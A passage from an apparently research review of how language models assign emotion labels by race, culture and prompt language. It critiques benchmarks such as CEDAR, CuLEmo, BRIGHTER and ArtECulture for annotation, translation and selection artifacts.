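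The study combined 2,100 short accounts of emotional events, such as a former friend spreading rumours, with 400 photographs of people with neutral expressions. The people identified themselves as Asian, Black, Latin or White, with 100 in each group, half of them women. Four open models with 8 to 13 billion parameters had to name, in one word, the main emotion the person would feel. The prompt stated the person's race and gender, showed a photograph, or did both.

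When given only text, the models answered "anger" about 34,300 times for Black people and 24,600 times for Asian people, a difference of about 40%. They chose "shame" most often for Asian people and "guilt" most often for White people. Every group faced the same events, so differences in the situations can't explain these results. The models also chose "anger" more often for men and "fear" more often for women. In most groups, they chose "sadness" more often for women too.

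In the photographs of Black people, the models chose "anger" more often for those with darker skin. Among Asian, Latin and White people with the same skin tone, the models chose "anger" most often for Latin people and "shame" most often for Asian people. The comparison among Black people used only 16 photographs per shade for each gender, so other differences between the faces could have contributed to the result.

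Most of the differences are statistically significant, but the study collected almost 29 million usable answers, enough to make even tiny differences significant. Its text-only prompts included 50 repetitions of the same question. The models refused to answer about a million times, most often for Black people. This left fewer answers to count, so the surplus of "anger" for Black people may be slightly understated.

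The study does not measure how a model treats people from different countries. All its prompts were in English, and a photograph of a Black person does not show whether that person grew up in Chicago or Nairobi.

### Does the picture or the text determine the answer?

In the study by Kamruzzaman and colleagues, racial differences were largest when the prompt gave race only in words, smallest when it showed only a photograph, and in between when it did both.

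The models correctly identified a person's race from the photographs 77% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The researchers conclude that the models recognised race but mostly didn't base the emotion on it unless the text mentioned it. Errors in identifying race explain part of the weaker effect. If they were spread evenly over the other three races, they would shrink any gap between two groups by about 31%. But these errors can't explain why stating race in words had less effect with a photograph than without one, since both prompts stated the person's race.

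The combined prompt differs from the photograph-only prompt by just one added sentence, which states the race and gender of the person in the picture. Adding that sentence widened the racial differences. The text-only prompt is harder to compare with these two because it is about what "an Asian Female" would feel, while the others are about one particular person. A question about a whole group may elicit a stereotype with or without a picture.

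*Evaluating the Impact of Racial Cues on MLLMs Judgements* (Kamruzzaman and Kim, 2025) reports a similar pattern for other labels. Racial cues in words increased bias sharply, and four open models were far more likely to call the same remark "very offensive" when the text attributed it to a Black person. The stronger effect of words is therefore less likely to be specific to emotion labels, though the two studies share a lead author.

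Text about the viewer can also change a model's answer about the same image. Azari and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-Omni a video of a face and told it to answer as an unfriendly and dominant person. The model stopped choosing "amazed" and "excited" and chose only "surprised". ArtECulture uses the same artwork for all three cultures, so only the text can make a model change its label from one culture to another. The accuracy scores don't show how often the models did so.

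Dai and colleagues' method of selecting pictures for CEDAR guarantees that each one changed GPT-4.5's answer. They don't report how other models answer the same 400 questions without the pictures. That test would show whether the surplus of "amusement" and the shortfall in "contentment" come from the pictures or the text.

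## How much of the skew comes from the way the tests were built?

The way researchers build a test can create differences between languages that look cultural, and in some data sets it probably accounts for most of them. The clearest case is CuLEmo's German data, where a program that always answered "neutral" would beat every model tested by at least 15 points. In CEDAR, the choice of scenes and the translation of the emotion words probably affect the size of the skew. But they can't explain all of it, because Mistral Small 3.2 uses "anger" five times as often as people do, while GPT-4o, given the same scenes and word lists, uses it about as often as people do.

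### Where the scenes and texts come from

In BRIGHTER, the kind of text varies by language. The Yoruba texts are news, the Afrikaans texts come from speeches, and the Algerian Arabic texts are sentences from a novel translated from French. The German texts come from nine Reddit forums, including one about depression and one about relationships. Muhammad and colleagues attribute the varying mix of labels to these sources.

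The share of training texts with none of the six emotions ranges from 0% in Spanish to 55% in Swahili. The Spanish texts are 3,875 YouTube comments, and they all express an emotion almost certainly because of how the researchers chose them. Differences between the Yoruba and German labels could likewise arise because the Yoruba texts come from news and the German texts from Reddit.

CEDAR avoids this problem by using the same scenes in every language, but the roughly 42,000 statements that Dai and colleagues started from covered some cultures more than others. About a third came from JETHICS, a Japanese collection of ethical and everyday situations. Another 8% came from a collection about Arab culture, and no comparable collection covered Hindi, Spanish or Swahili. Stories about breaking Japanese rules of conduct could well make "embarrassment" more common among the Japanese labels. Dai and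 colleagues don't report how many of the final scenes came from each source.

GPT-4.5 wrote all of CEDAR's stories in English, even those based on Japanese or Arabic statements. Dai and colleagues told it to leave out places and nationalities, and a later step turned characters such as "a Chinese student, Wei" into "you". Annotators therefore can't tell whether a custom is supposed to be their own. In one scene, a host explains eating with the right hand, and "you" try eating with your hands for the first time. Chinese, English, Japanese and Spanish speakers settled on embarrassment. Many Hindi speakers have eaten this way all their lives, so they would have to imagine it being new to them.

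CuLEmo's questions were also first written in English. Belay and colleagues translated them with Google Translate and had native speakers check the results. They argue that translation did no harm because the questions are simple and contain no emotion words. But some of the English questions are hard to understand. One asks how you would feel when you "crossed an older man in the street", and another when you "were expected to wash other legs". Someone who doesn't know the custom behind such a question has little to react to and may well choose "neutral".

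### Which scenes CEDAR kept

Dai and colleagues wanted scenes that evoke different emotions in different cultures, and they used language models to find them. Three models (GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) labelled each candidate scene seven times, once for each language. The instruction was in English and told the model that it was a native speaker of the language from a country where people speak it. The researchers then selected scenes as follows:

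1. They discarded a scene if the three models gave three different answers for the same language.
2. They took the models' majority answer for each language and discarded the scene if that answer was the same in all seven.
3. They grouped the remaining 7,000 or so scenes by similarity and kept the one in each group whose answers were most spread out over the quarters of the valence-arousal plane.

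This left the 1,166 text scenes, under 3% of the candidates. The picture scenes went through a similar selection.

Discarding scenes for which a model gives the same answer in every language can raise its error rate. Suppose people in all seven languages agree about a set of scenes, and a model is right 95% of the time in each language, with errors independent across languages. It would be right in all seven languages on about 70% of the scenes. Discarding those scenes would raise its measured error rate from 5% to about 17%, even though neither the model nor people's answers had changed.

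The same step can also hide errors, because it removes scenes where people differ but the models don't. In CuLEmo, Belay and colleagues print GPT-4's answers to seven questions on which the countries' majority labels differed. GPT-4 gave the same answer for all six countries on six of the seven, including the one about tipping. If Belay and colleagues had filtered their questions by GPT-4's answers, as Dai and colleagues did with their three models, they would have discarded those six. CEDAR therefore can't contain a cultural difference that the filtering models missed entirely.

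These two effects work in opposite directions, and nobody has measured which is larger. Researchers could find out by having people label a random sample of the discarded scenes.

The last step may also affect which emotions the models seem to overuse. If the answers behind the selected scenes were spread evenly over the four quarters of the plane, 25% would be unpleasant, excited emotions such as anger and fear. People chose such emotions for 14% of the text scenes, so an even spread would exceed their share by 11 points, close to the 10.6 points that Dai and colleagues report for Claude.

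The match may be a coincidence. In the actual test, the models answered a different prompt, in the language of the scene and without the instruction to be a native speaker. Gemini 2.5 Flash also took part in the filtering, yet its published ratios imply a lean of only about 4 points, while Mistral Small 3.2 took no part and leans by 16.8 points. The selection may add to the surplus of "anger" and "fear", but it can't be the main reason the size of that surplus differs between models.

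Claude and Gemini helped to select the scenes they were tested on, which makes comparisons with other models less fair. The selection lowered their scores by removing scenes they would have labelled correctly in every language, but raised them by removing scenes on which the three filtering models completely disagreed. Gemini came first on text and Claude came sixth, about three points behind. With gaps this small, a different selection could easily change the order.

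The extra filter for pictures kept only those that changed GPT-4.5's answer, so it could also remove scenes the model would have labelled correctly. At least one picture scene has no story, just the question of how "you" feel about "this event". Without the image, GPT-4.5 could only give a default answer, so the filter removed scenes like this when the default happened to be right.

Dai and colleagues reply that they used the models' labels "solely for data selection and filtering" and that people chose all the final labels. This is a good answer to the worry that the gold labels are really model output. But the filter determined which scenes Japanese speakers saw, so CEDAR's counts of embarrassment labels are weak evidence about how often they feel embarrassed in general.

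### The words on the answer list

CEDAR's models chose labels from a list translated into each language, and the translations don't mean quite the same thing. The table shows the words for "embarrassment" and "awe", with the number of text scenes for which each label won the vote.

| Language | "Embarrassment" | Usual meaning | Scenes | "Awe" | Usual meaning | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
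| Arabic | *iḥrāj* | awkwardness, embarrassment | 225 | *rahba* | dread, awe | 46 |
| Chinese | *gāngà* | awkwardness | 248 | *jìngwèi* | reverence mixed with fear | 47 |
| English | embarrassment | | 166 | awe | | 46 |
| Hindi | *sharmindagī* | shame, embarrassment | 151 | *vismay* | wonder, astonishment | 55 |
| Japanese | *hazukashisa* | embarrassment, shyness, shame | 326 | *ikei* | reverence | 58 |
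| Spanish | *vergüenza* | shame, embarrassment | 187 | *asombro* | amazement | 69 |
| Swahili | *aibu* | shame, disgrace, embarrassment | 143 | *kicho* | awe, fear | 58 |

The Hindi and Swahili words cover both shame and embarrassment, yet they have the lowest counts, while the narrower Chinese and Arabic words have two of the three highest. A word's main connotation may matter more than its breadth. Choosing *aibu* for a kiss on the cheek comes close to calling the kiss shameful, whereas choosing *gāngà* only calls it awkward. Some of the gap between Japanese and Swahili could therefore come from the words, even if speakers of both felt equally uncomfortable.

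The Spanish word for awe may explain two differences in Dai and colleagues' printed examples. In one scene, "you" learn where your surname may come from. English and Japanese speakers chose surprise, while Spanish speakers chose *asombro*, which counts as awe but is close in meaning to surprise. In another, "you" arrive at a courthouse after being selected through a legal process. Spanish speakers chose fear, while speakers of the other six languages chose awe, perhaps because *asombro* doesn't suggest fear. But Hindi speakers chose *vismay*, their word for awe, even though it doesn't suggest fear either.

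Dai and colleagues also place awe in the pleasant, calm quarter of the valence-arousal plane, which suits *ikei* but not *rahba*. If Arabic speakers chose *rahba* because a scene frightened them, their answers count towards the wrong quarter, and a model that answered "fear" would seem wrong about both pleasantness and arousal.

All of this assumes that people and models chose from the same words. Dai and colleagues publish the lists they gave the models, but they don't say which words the annotators saw. If the two lists differed, some of the errors attributed to the models would be the researchers' translation errors.

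### Why are 87% of CuLEmo's German labels neutral?

Even the best model on the German questions, Ministral-8B with German prompts, scored only 72%. The 87% fits the study's other figures. With so many neutral labels, Germany should agree with the Emirates on about 58% of the questions, the share for which neutral was the winning label in the Emirates. The two countries agreed on 55%.

Culture plausibly explains part of this. Belay and colleagues looked for situations that matter in at least one of the six countries, and many of these, such as someone accepting a gift with one hand or a woman eating in the street, are unlikely to bother a German.

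But this doesn't explain some of the other German labels. The majority answer to being accepted as a medical student was joy in the other five countries and neutral in Germany, where many more people want to study medicine than get a place. Neutral was also the majority answer in Germany to parents arranging a marriage without the person's input.

German speakers don't generally avoid emotion labels either. In BRIGHTER, annotators labeled only about a quarter of the German texts as having no emotion. The comparison is rough because they were judging other people's posts, many from emotional forums, but the difference is very large.

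The way Belay and colleagues recruited annotators is a more likely cause. They found most of them on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Workers had to be in the target country and have more than 1,000 approved tasks, with an approval rate of at least 99%. The researchers assumed that people living in a country were native to it or had adopted its culture. Questions about feelings have no wrong answers to reject, so a high approval rate doesn't show that someone answers them with care, and "neutral" is the easiest answer for anyone in a hurry.

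Recruitment also differed between countries. Mechanical Turk had too few Amharic speakers, so Belay and colleagues recruited local people for the Ethiopian labels. This difference might explain part of the gap between Germany's neutral labels and Ethiopia's many anger labels.

The answer list may also have pushed people towards "neutral". The German prompt for the models uses *Wut* for anger, which is closer to rage than the everyday word *Ärger* is. If the annotators saw the same list, someone mildly annoyed by a late colleague had no obvious word to choose. In the Hindi and Amharic prompts, the word for "neutral" means something like "normal", which is not quite the same as feeling nothing.

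The majority vote then exaggerates any difference in individual answers. Suppose 60% of the individual answers to every German question are neutral and the rest are split evenly between two emotions. Neutral would then win about 85% of the questions that the first five votes decide. If only 40% of the individual answers in the United States were neutral, with the rest split the same way, neutral would win about 49%. These results are close to the published 87% and 50.5%, so a 20-point difference in individual answers could become a 36-point difference in gold labels.

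Careless or unrepresentative annotators, whose effect was exaggerated by the vote, therefore seem a better explanation for most of the German result than an unemotional culture. CuLEmo's individual votes would help to settle this by showing whether a few people chose "neutral" almost every time. Muhammad and colleagues released the equivalent data for BRIGHTER.

Until then, a model's accuracy on the German questions mainly measures how often it answers "neutral". The Emirati results have a milder form of the same problem. Always answering "neutral" there would score 58%. All 11 models scored lower than that with Arabic prompts, and eight did with English prompts.

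### What voting rules do to rare emotions

Emotions that people find hard to agree on tend to lose votes to "neutral". In *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations*, Ben Khalifa, Bezançon and colleagues (2026) took 200 lines from each of four English dialogue collections, two of them based on the sitcom *Friends*. Four people relabelled every line, and the researchers counted the original label as a fifth vote. At least four of the five votes matched on only 35% of lines, and most of those lines were labelled neutral. Fear and disgust mostly appeared where people disagreed. The researchers chose a sample that included every emotion, so agreement on ordinary dialogue may be higher.

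They conclude that many apparent model errors come from ambiguous lines. Ambiguity can also affect how often each label appears in the answer key. Where the most common answer becomes the label, neutral can win with a minority of the votes if the other annotators recognize that the speaker is upset but split their votes between fear, sadness and disgust. A model that answered "fear" for some of these lines would then seem to overuse that label.

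BRIGHTER's rule creates a different problem, because the number of annotators per text varies by language. An emotion counts if at least two people notice it and the average rating exceeds 0.5. Two people labelled each Tatar text, three each Swahili text, five each Chinese text and seven each German text. Suppose that every annotator has a 30% chance of noticing anger in a text and always rates it 2 out of 3 when they do. Under the published rule, this is how often the text would get the label:

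| Annotators per text | Example | Chance that "anger" counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Tatar | 9% |
| 3 | Swahili | 22% |
| 5 | Chinese | 47% |
| 7 | German | 67% |

Equally sensitive readers would thus give the German texts three times as many anger labels as the Swahili ones. A model that used "anger" equally often in both languages would seem to overuse it in Swahili and underuse it in German.

The data fit the rule only partly. As it predicts, no Tatar text has more than one emotion, and most Swahili texts have none. But texts in Nigerian Pidgin also had three annotators each, and fewer than 5% are neutral. The sources and the annotators must matter as well.

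### Answers that don't match the list

A model can also lose points because the researchers' software can't match its answer to a label. Ministral-8B scored 61% on CuLEmo's Emirati questions with English prompts but 6% with Arabic ones, below the roughly 17% expected from random picks among six labels. When the only labels were positive, negative and neutral, it still scored 6%, against 33% for random picks.

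A model that didn't understand Arabic would score about as well as guessing, not far below it. Ministral-8B probably gave answers that the software couldn't recognise, perhaps in another language or in whole sentences. Belay and colleagues extracted the answers with a tool called PEDANTS and don't report how many it failed to match. The 6% therefore shows that the model didn't follow the Arabic instructions, but not which emotions it would assign to people in the Emirates.

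For CEDAR, Dai and colleagues probably left out answers they couldn't use instead of counting them as wrong. A model's accuracy on 400 pictures should be a multiple of 0.25 percentage points, but most of the published figures are not. GPT-4o's 36.34% in English, for example, matches 145 correct answers out of 399. A model that often failed to give a usable answer would therefore score poorly on CuLEmo but might still score well on CEDAR.

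They also set a limit of 128 tokens (words or parts of words), although several of the models write out their reasoning before answering. If the limit covered the reasoning, those models may sometimes have run out of space before naming an emotion.

Unusable answers can also distort the prediction ratio. If a model used every label in the right proportion but a fifth of its answers were unusable, and researchers kept those items in the human counts, all its ratios would be 0.8 and it would seem to underuse every emotion.

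Small changes in the prompt's wording also affect scores. Muhammad and colleagues tried three wordings of the same English prompt on BRIGHTER's English texts. Dolly-v2-12B's scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.45. Llama 3.3 scored highest with two of the wordings, and Mixtral with the third.

### A test that would isolate culture

ArtECulture comes closest to a good design, because Chen and colleagues used labels from three language communities for the same artworks, which need no translation. But each community had its own translated list of emotions, so culture, language and the wording of the list still vary together. Each community also provided only about 4.5 annotations per picture.

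A better test would separate them. Native speakers would write an equal number of scenes in each language, and translators would translate every scene into all the other languages. The researchers would then test models on a random sample of these scenes. To include more scenes on which cultures differ, they could select scenes using votes from a separate group of people, so that the selection didn't depend on any model.

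They would recruit annotators in the same way everywhere, include a few questions with obvious answers to catch careless ones, and publish every vote. Several extra comparisons would then show where a difference comes from:

| Comparison | What stays the same | What a difference would show |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate panels in Japan | country, language, scenes | chance and the habits of individual annotators |
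| Bilingual people using the Japanese and the English list for the same English scenes | people, scenes | the meaning of the emotion words |
| Spanish speakers in Mexico and in Spain | language, word list, scenes | differences between the countries |
| Scenes written in Japan and scenes written in Kenya, labelled by the same people | people, word list | where the scenes came from |

A difference between Japanese and Kenyan panels is good evidence of a cultural effect if it is larger than the difference between two Japanese panels and isn't explained by the word lists or the origin of the scenes. Researchers could then give models the same scenes and lists, count unusable answers separately, and check whether the models' labels change between countries as much as people's do.

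The main part of such a test is feasible. With 1,000 scenes, seven languages and 20 annotators per scene in each language, enough for two panels of ten, it would need 140,000 judgements, about one and a half times as many as ArtECulture contains.

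## Does the language of the prompt change the emotion chosen?

Prompting a model in a language other than English changes many of the emotion labels it chooses, but rarely brings them closer to those chosen by native speakers of that language. The most likely reasons are that some models interpret the language poorly and that some use certain emotion words too often and others too rarely.

In the main CEDAR test, a Japanese scene comes with a Japanese instruction, a Japanese list of emotions and gold labels from Japanese speakers. Any of these could explain a poor score. A crossed design helps to separate them by pairing every prompt language with every culture, which gives nine combinations for three languages. If English and Japanese prompts get different scores against the same Japanese gold labels, the prompt must be the cause. If the same English prompt produces answers that match English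 viewers' labels better than Arabic viewers' labels, the prompt language can't be the whole explanation. The design doesn't separate the instruction from the list of emotions, because researchers normally translate both.

### Two crossed tests

Dai and colleagues tested two models by keeping each CEDAR scene in its own language and changing the language of the prompt around it. On the Japanese picture items, Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 30.46% with Japanese prompts, 39.30% with Arabic ones and 44.14% with English ones. The pictures and gold labels were the same each time, so the model probably changed its answer on at least one picture in ten.

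Unusable answers may account for some of the gap. No whole number of correct answers out of 400 gives 44.14%, but 162 out of 367 does. Even if the other 33 answers counted as wrong, English prompts would score 40.5%, about ten points above Japanese prompts. The typical gap is probably smaller, because Dai and colleagues singled this case out, but they report that English prompts did better in general.

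Artworks allow a cleaner test because they have no accompanying story to translate. Chen and colleagues asked Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B to predict the reactions of English, Chinese and Arabic viewers, using prompts in all three languages:

| Viewers | English prompts | Chinese prompts | Arabic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English viewers | 57.58% | 49.04% | 48.46% |
| Chinese viewers | 49.63% | 38.73% | 36.38% |
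| Arabic viewers | 37.85% | 30.04% | 38.00% |

For Chinese viewers, English prompts scored 10.9 points higher than Chinese ones, but for Arabic viewers, English and Arabic prompts differed by only one artwork out of 679.

The model scored 8 to 11 points lower with Chinese prompts than with English ones for every group of viewers. The drop was largest for Chinese viewers, although it should have been smallest for them if Chinese prompts made the model apply Chinese norms. With Arabic prompts, the score fell by 9 points for English viewers and 13 for Chinese viewers, but did not change for Arabic viewers. This suggests that Arabic prompts help the model predict Arabic viewers' reactions, by just enough to offset a general disadvantage of prompting in Arabic.

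The choice of viewers affected accuracy more than the choice of prompt language. Averaged over the three prompt languages, accuracy was 52% for English viewers and 35% for Arabic ones. Averaged over the viewers, it ranged from 39% with Chinese prompts to 48% with English ones.

### What happens when the prompt names a country?

Some CuLEmo prompts include the sentence "You live in [country]." Belay and colleagues report that this sentence improved accuracy with prompts in the local language by 1 to 21 points, but their tables don't support the larger figures. The 21-point gain is for GPT-4 in Hindi, but it scored 41% without the country and 40% with it. The figure seems to come from a mix-up with the simpler positive-negative-neutral task, where GPT-4 scored 62% in Hindi with the country named. The reported gains of 9 points in Amharic and 6 in German are consistent with the same mistake.

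Ten models took the emotion test under all the conditions in this table, which gives their average accuracy:

| Country and local language | English prompt, country named | Local language, country named | Local language, no country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico (Spanish) | 55% | 54% | 54% |
| United Arab Emirates (Arabic) | 51% | 41% | 40% |
| Germany (German) | 49% | 45% | 42% |
| Ethiopia (Amharic) | 47% | 32% | 32% |
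| India (Hindi) | 38% | 33% | 32% |

Naming the country in local-language prompts raised accuracy by one point on average. Accuracy rose in 28 of the 50 combinations of model and language and fell in 18. The largest gain was nine points, for Aya-101 in Arabic. German had the highest average gain, but 87% of the German gold labels are neutral, so answering "neutral" slightly more often would be enough to produce it.

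Naming the country in the English prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy outside the United States by only three points on average, even though the English question is otherwise identical for all six countries. This is consistent with GPT-4's tendency to give the same answer for every country. Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, became 5 to 21 points less accurate outside the United States when the English prompt named the country.

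Prompting a model in a country's language is therefore not interchangeable with asking it to answer as a person from that country. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, a 2026 paper on interpersonal advice in 12 languages, also found that the effects of prompting methods varied substantially by model.

### Where the claim about English norms comes from

The claim that multilingual models carry the emotional norms of English speakers goes back to Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural*. They first measured the distances between the embeddings (the lists of numbers a model uses to represent pieces of text) of 271 emotion words in English, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. They could then compare two models by checking whether the same emotions were close together in both.

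The multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa arranged English emotions much as an English-only model did, with an average correlation of 0.76. For the other three languages, the correlation between XLM-RoBERTa and a single-language model was only 0.32 to 0.38. The Japanese and English arrangements were almost unrelated in the two single-language models (0.06) but fairly similar in XLM-RoBERTa (0.49). Havaldar and colleagues concluded that multilingual training anchors other languages' emotion words to English.

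The evidence is suggestive, but the test started from 271 English words, which machine translation turned into only 210 different Chinese ones. The single-language models were also trained on different text, which could make their arrangements differ even if the cultures didn't.

Havaldar and colleagues tested whether the embeddings reflected a known cultural difference in pride and shame. Earlier psychological research found that Americans express pride more openly, while Japanese people accept shame more readily. The researchers therefore expected English "proud" to be more pleasant and more activated than its Japanese counterpart, and English "ashamed" to be more unpleasant. The embeddings weakly supported the expected differences in pleasantness but not the one in activation, and the researchers called the result inconclusive.

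They also measured how likely OpenAI's GPT-3 was to continue six situations, such as receiving an award in front of coworkers, with "I feel proud" or "I feel embarrassed". Pride wasn't consistently more likely in English, nor was shame in Japanese. The comparison is rough because a sentence's total probability also depends on how many pieces the model splits it into, which varies by language.

Eight volunteers, two per language, rated how well GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers to 19 questions fitted a native speaker. For Chinese and Japanese, answers to English prompts that named the country got better ratings than answers to prompts in the language itself. When asked in Japanese about confronting a friend at the friend's home, GPT-4 called it fun and exciting. But the Japanese question used *taiketsu suru*, which can also mean facing off in a contest, so GPT-4 may have been describing a game.

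The crossed tests confirm, with far more items, that English prompts can work better for Chinese and Japanese gold labels. Other work suggests that models don't always apply American norms. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026) measured how much more emotional people and models judge women to be than men. The gap in American ratings was 0.98 standard deviations, and none of Claude, GPT and Gemini matched it when prompted in English. Two models focused on East Asian languages scored 0.54 and 0.52 when prompted in Japanese, close to the gap of 0.47 in Japanese ratings. HyperCLOVA X, a Korean model, scored only 0.16 in Korean against a human gap of 0.41, so training for a language doesn't guarantee a match.

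*Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) asked models how they would ideally like to feel. English prompts produced higher ratings than Chinese ones for excited, pleasant states (4.52 against 4.12), as research on American and Chinese ideals predicts. But they also produced higher ratings for calm, pleasant states (4.93 against 4.72), where the same research predicts higher ratings in Chinese. In this test, English prompts raised the ratings in general instead of shifting them toward American ideals.

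### Do models simply understand some languages poorly?

Models' poor command of some languages explains much of the effect of prompt language. In CuLEmo, replacing English prompts with local ones lowered scores by 15 points in Amharic and one point in Spanish. On BRIGHTER, Muhammad and colleagues found that English prompts usually did better, with marked gains in languages such as Hausa and Emakhuwa. An exception was Qwen2.5-72B, which labelled Algerian Arabic texts better with prompts in Modern Standard Arabic.

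If poor command of a language causes the disadvantage, models that handle the language well should not show it. Gemini 1.5 Flash fits this prediction. Its CuLEmo scores with English and local-language prompts were within two points of each other in all five languages, including Amharic, where GPT-4's score fell from 54% with English prompts to 29% with Amharic ones.

Tak (2025), in *Investigating Emotional Reasoning and Appraisal Bias in LLMs*, also found little effect of prompt language. The study tested GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 on 5,636 accounts in which English, French and German speakers described their own emotional experiences. The models did as well on the French and German accounts with English prompts as with prompts in the account's own language. They identified joy and anger well but had trouble with shame, fear and irritation. The result shows that a mismatch between the languages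 of the prompt and the text need not reduce performance, but it is weak evidence about languages such as Amharic or Swahili, because French and German are among the best-represented languages in training data.

The direction of translation may matter too. CuLEmo's questions were written in English and then translated into the local languages. *CulturALL* (2026), a test of cultural knowledge and reasoning, translated native-language questions into English. The score in English was 36.4%, about eight points below the score in the original languages. In both tests, scores were higher in the language in which the questions were first written, so some of the apparent advantage of English in CuLEmo may come from better-worded questions.

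A model's command of the prompt language can't explain every effect. In *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026), all four models tested were better at detecting American stereotypes when prompted in Dutch than in English. Mistral detected 21% of them with English prompts, 28% with Dutch and 42% with Chinese. The paper suggests that safety training, which happens mostly in English, makes models more reluctant to label something a stereotype when the prompt is in English. It is unknown whether such training also affects emotion labels.

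### English inside the model

Another explanation is that models convert other languages into something like English before they choose an answer. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) used the logit lens, which reads a model's intermediate layers as if they were its final output. For sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, the words that carry most of the meaning first appeared in a form close to English. *LinguaMap* (2026) cites several other studies with similar results.

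Not all models make this conversion. According to *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025), models adapted to Japanese default to Japanese instead, and English is less dominant in Aya-23, whose training data has a more even mix of languages.

This explanation fits GPT-4's identical answers for six countries better than it fits Gemma's 14-point gap between Japanese and English prompts. If a model turned every prompt into English without loss, it would apply the same norms every time, and the prompt language would make no difference. Under this explanation, Gemma's gap must come from errors in the conversion, for example when the model has to express an English-like "embarrassment" with a Japanese word from the list.

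Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, calculated a direction for each emotion by averaging a model's internal states over texts with the same emotion label. They compared these directions with ones from artificial sentences that expressed a single emotion. In the chat version of Llama 3.1, the average similarity (where 1 means the same direction) was 0.93 for English texts and 0.94 for Spanish, German, Hindi, Italian and French texts.

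They also trained a small add-on that pushes a model's internal state towards a chosen emotion. In Llama 3.1, it raised the share of answers naming that emotion from 9% to 83% in English and from 8% to 84% in the other languages. The effect was weakest in Hindi, where the share still rose by about 50 percentage points on average across models. These models therefore seem to represent an emotion in much the same way whatever the language.

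A shared representation isn't necessarily culturally neutral. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) found the same arrangement of emotions in different small models. The paper suggests that training to predict text may always lead to this arrangement, that the models may have learned from overlapping texts, or that the arrangement may reflect how English in particular expresses emotion. Its data can't distinguish between these explanations.

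Single neurons seem less consistent across languages than whole directions. *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) mentions earlier work in which neurons linked to an emotion in one language often did not respond to it in others. Both findings can be true because different neurons can contribute to the same direction.

A model may represent emotions internally and still score low because it hasn't properly started on the task. In *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models*, Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B an instruction without examples and got a macro F1 of 0.18 on Chinese texts. They then ran the model on English texts with five worked examples in each prompt, recorded part of its internal activity and averaged it. Adding this average to the model's internal state while it processed the Chinese texts raised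 the score to 0.44, the same as with Chinese examples. The starting score is probably too low, because the researchers counted only the first word, or piece of a word, of each answer. Much of the improvement could therefore come from getting the model to begin its answer with an emotion label.

### Stereotypes and label priors

Dai and colleagues suggest that a prompt in the same language as the scene may amplify cultural stereotypes, but they don't test this. If models followed the stereotype that Japanese people are easily embarrassed, for example, they should answer "embarrassment" too often in Japanese. But on CEDAR's text scenes, most models gave that answer too rarely. Some other stereotype might still affect their answers about the pictures, and checking would require label counts for each combination of prompt and scene language.

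There is better evidence for label priors, a model's tendency to favor certain labels before it processes the item. Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024), in *The Strong Pull of Prior Knowledge in Large Language Models*, studied a closely related tendency using English tweets and Reddit comments. They gave models up to 25 example texts with emotion labels and asked them to label new texts. In a second version of the prompt, they replaced each example's label with one drawn at random from the data set. These labels didn't show which emotion fits which text, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in training.

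The researchers then found that the larger models' answers after correct examples were closer to their answers after random examples than to the gold labels. This tendency was stronger in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 than in the 13-billion one. GPT-3.5 scored essentially no better with correct examples than with random ones, but it could follow examples that matched the way it already labelled emotions. When the researchers labelled the examples with its earlier answers and scored it against those answers, its score almost doubled.

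This "prior" includes the model's associations between texts and emotions as well as any preference for certain labels. It is less stable than the word suggests, because different random examples led to noticeably different answers. The models are also old by now. Still, the experiment shows that a model's own labelling tendencies can persist even when the prompt contains correct examples.

An experiment with artworks provides evidence that such habits depend on the language of the prompt. Chen and colleagues added notes to the prompt about which emotions viewers associate with things such as the moon or a crane. As a control, they replaced the relevant notes with randomly chosen ones, which don't help interpret the picture but do indicate which emotions are common. With Chinese prompts, the random notes raised Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy for Chinese viewers from 38.73% to 55.08%, a larger gain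 than switching to English prompts produced. With English prompts, accuracy for English viewers stayed at 57.58%, and with Arabic prompts, accuracy for Arabic viewers fell from 38.00% to 35.49%.

Chen and colleagues attribute the effect to the notes shifting the model's answers towards the test's usual mix of emotions. If so, much of the low Chinese score came from the model using the labels in the wrong proportions rather than from misunderstanding Chinese, which would be surprising in a model from a Chinese company. Researchers could test this directly by showing the model a blank image with the prompt in each language and counting which emotions it chooses.

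## Do models reproduce national norms or national stereotypes?

When researchers tell a model to answer as a person from a given country, its emotion labels change, but often not in the same way as people's labels differ between countries. The model's general tendencies, such as overusing "sadness" or rating warm feelings highly, usually affect the labels more than the assigned nationality does. Some of the national differences that models produce look like stereotypes, but in most cases nobody has the human data to check whether they are.

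### Norm, exaggeration and stereotype

Researchers test this with a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as a person of a stated nationality. They ask which emotion that person would feel and compare the model's answers with those of real people from that country.

Suppose 60% of Japanese people and 40% of Americans would feel embarrassed in some scene, and everyone else would feel happy. A model reproduces this norm if it outputs "embarrassment" at about those rates when prompted to respond as a Japanese person and as an American. If it outputs "embarrassment" in 95% of its runs as a Japanese person and 5% as an American, it exaggerates the difference between the countries and understates the variation within each. If people in both countries would feel embarrassed equally often, a model that still gave the label more often to Japanese personas would be reproducing a stereotype. A difference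 in the opposite direction from the human one would also have no basis in how people feel, but it might not match any popular belief.

Models that exaggerate national differences can score higher when accuracy is measured against majority labels. In the scene above, the majority label is embarrassment in Japan and happiness in the United States. The model that exaggerates would match the majority label 95% of the time in both countries, while the model that reproduces people's actual rates would match it only 60% of the time.

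### Shame for Asia, fear for Africa

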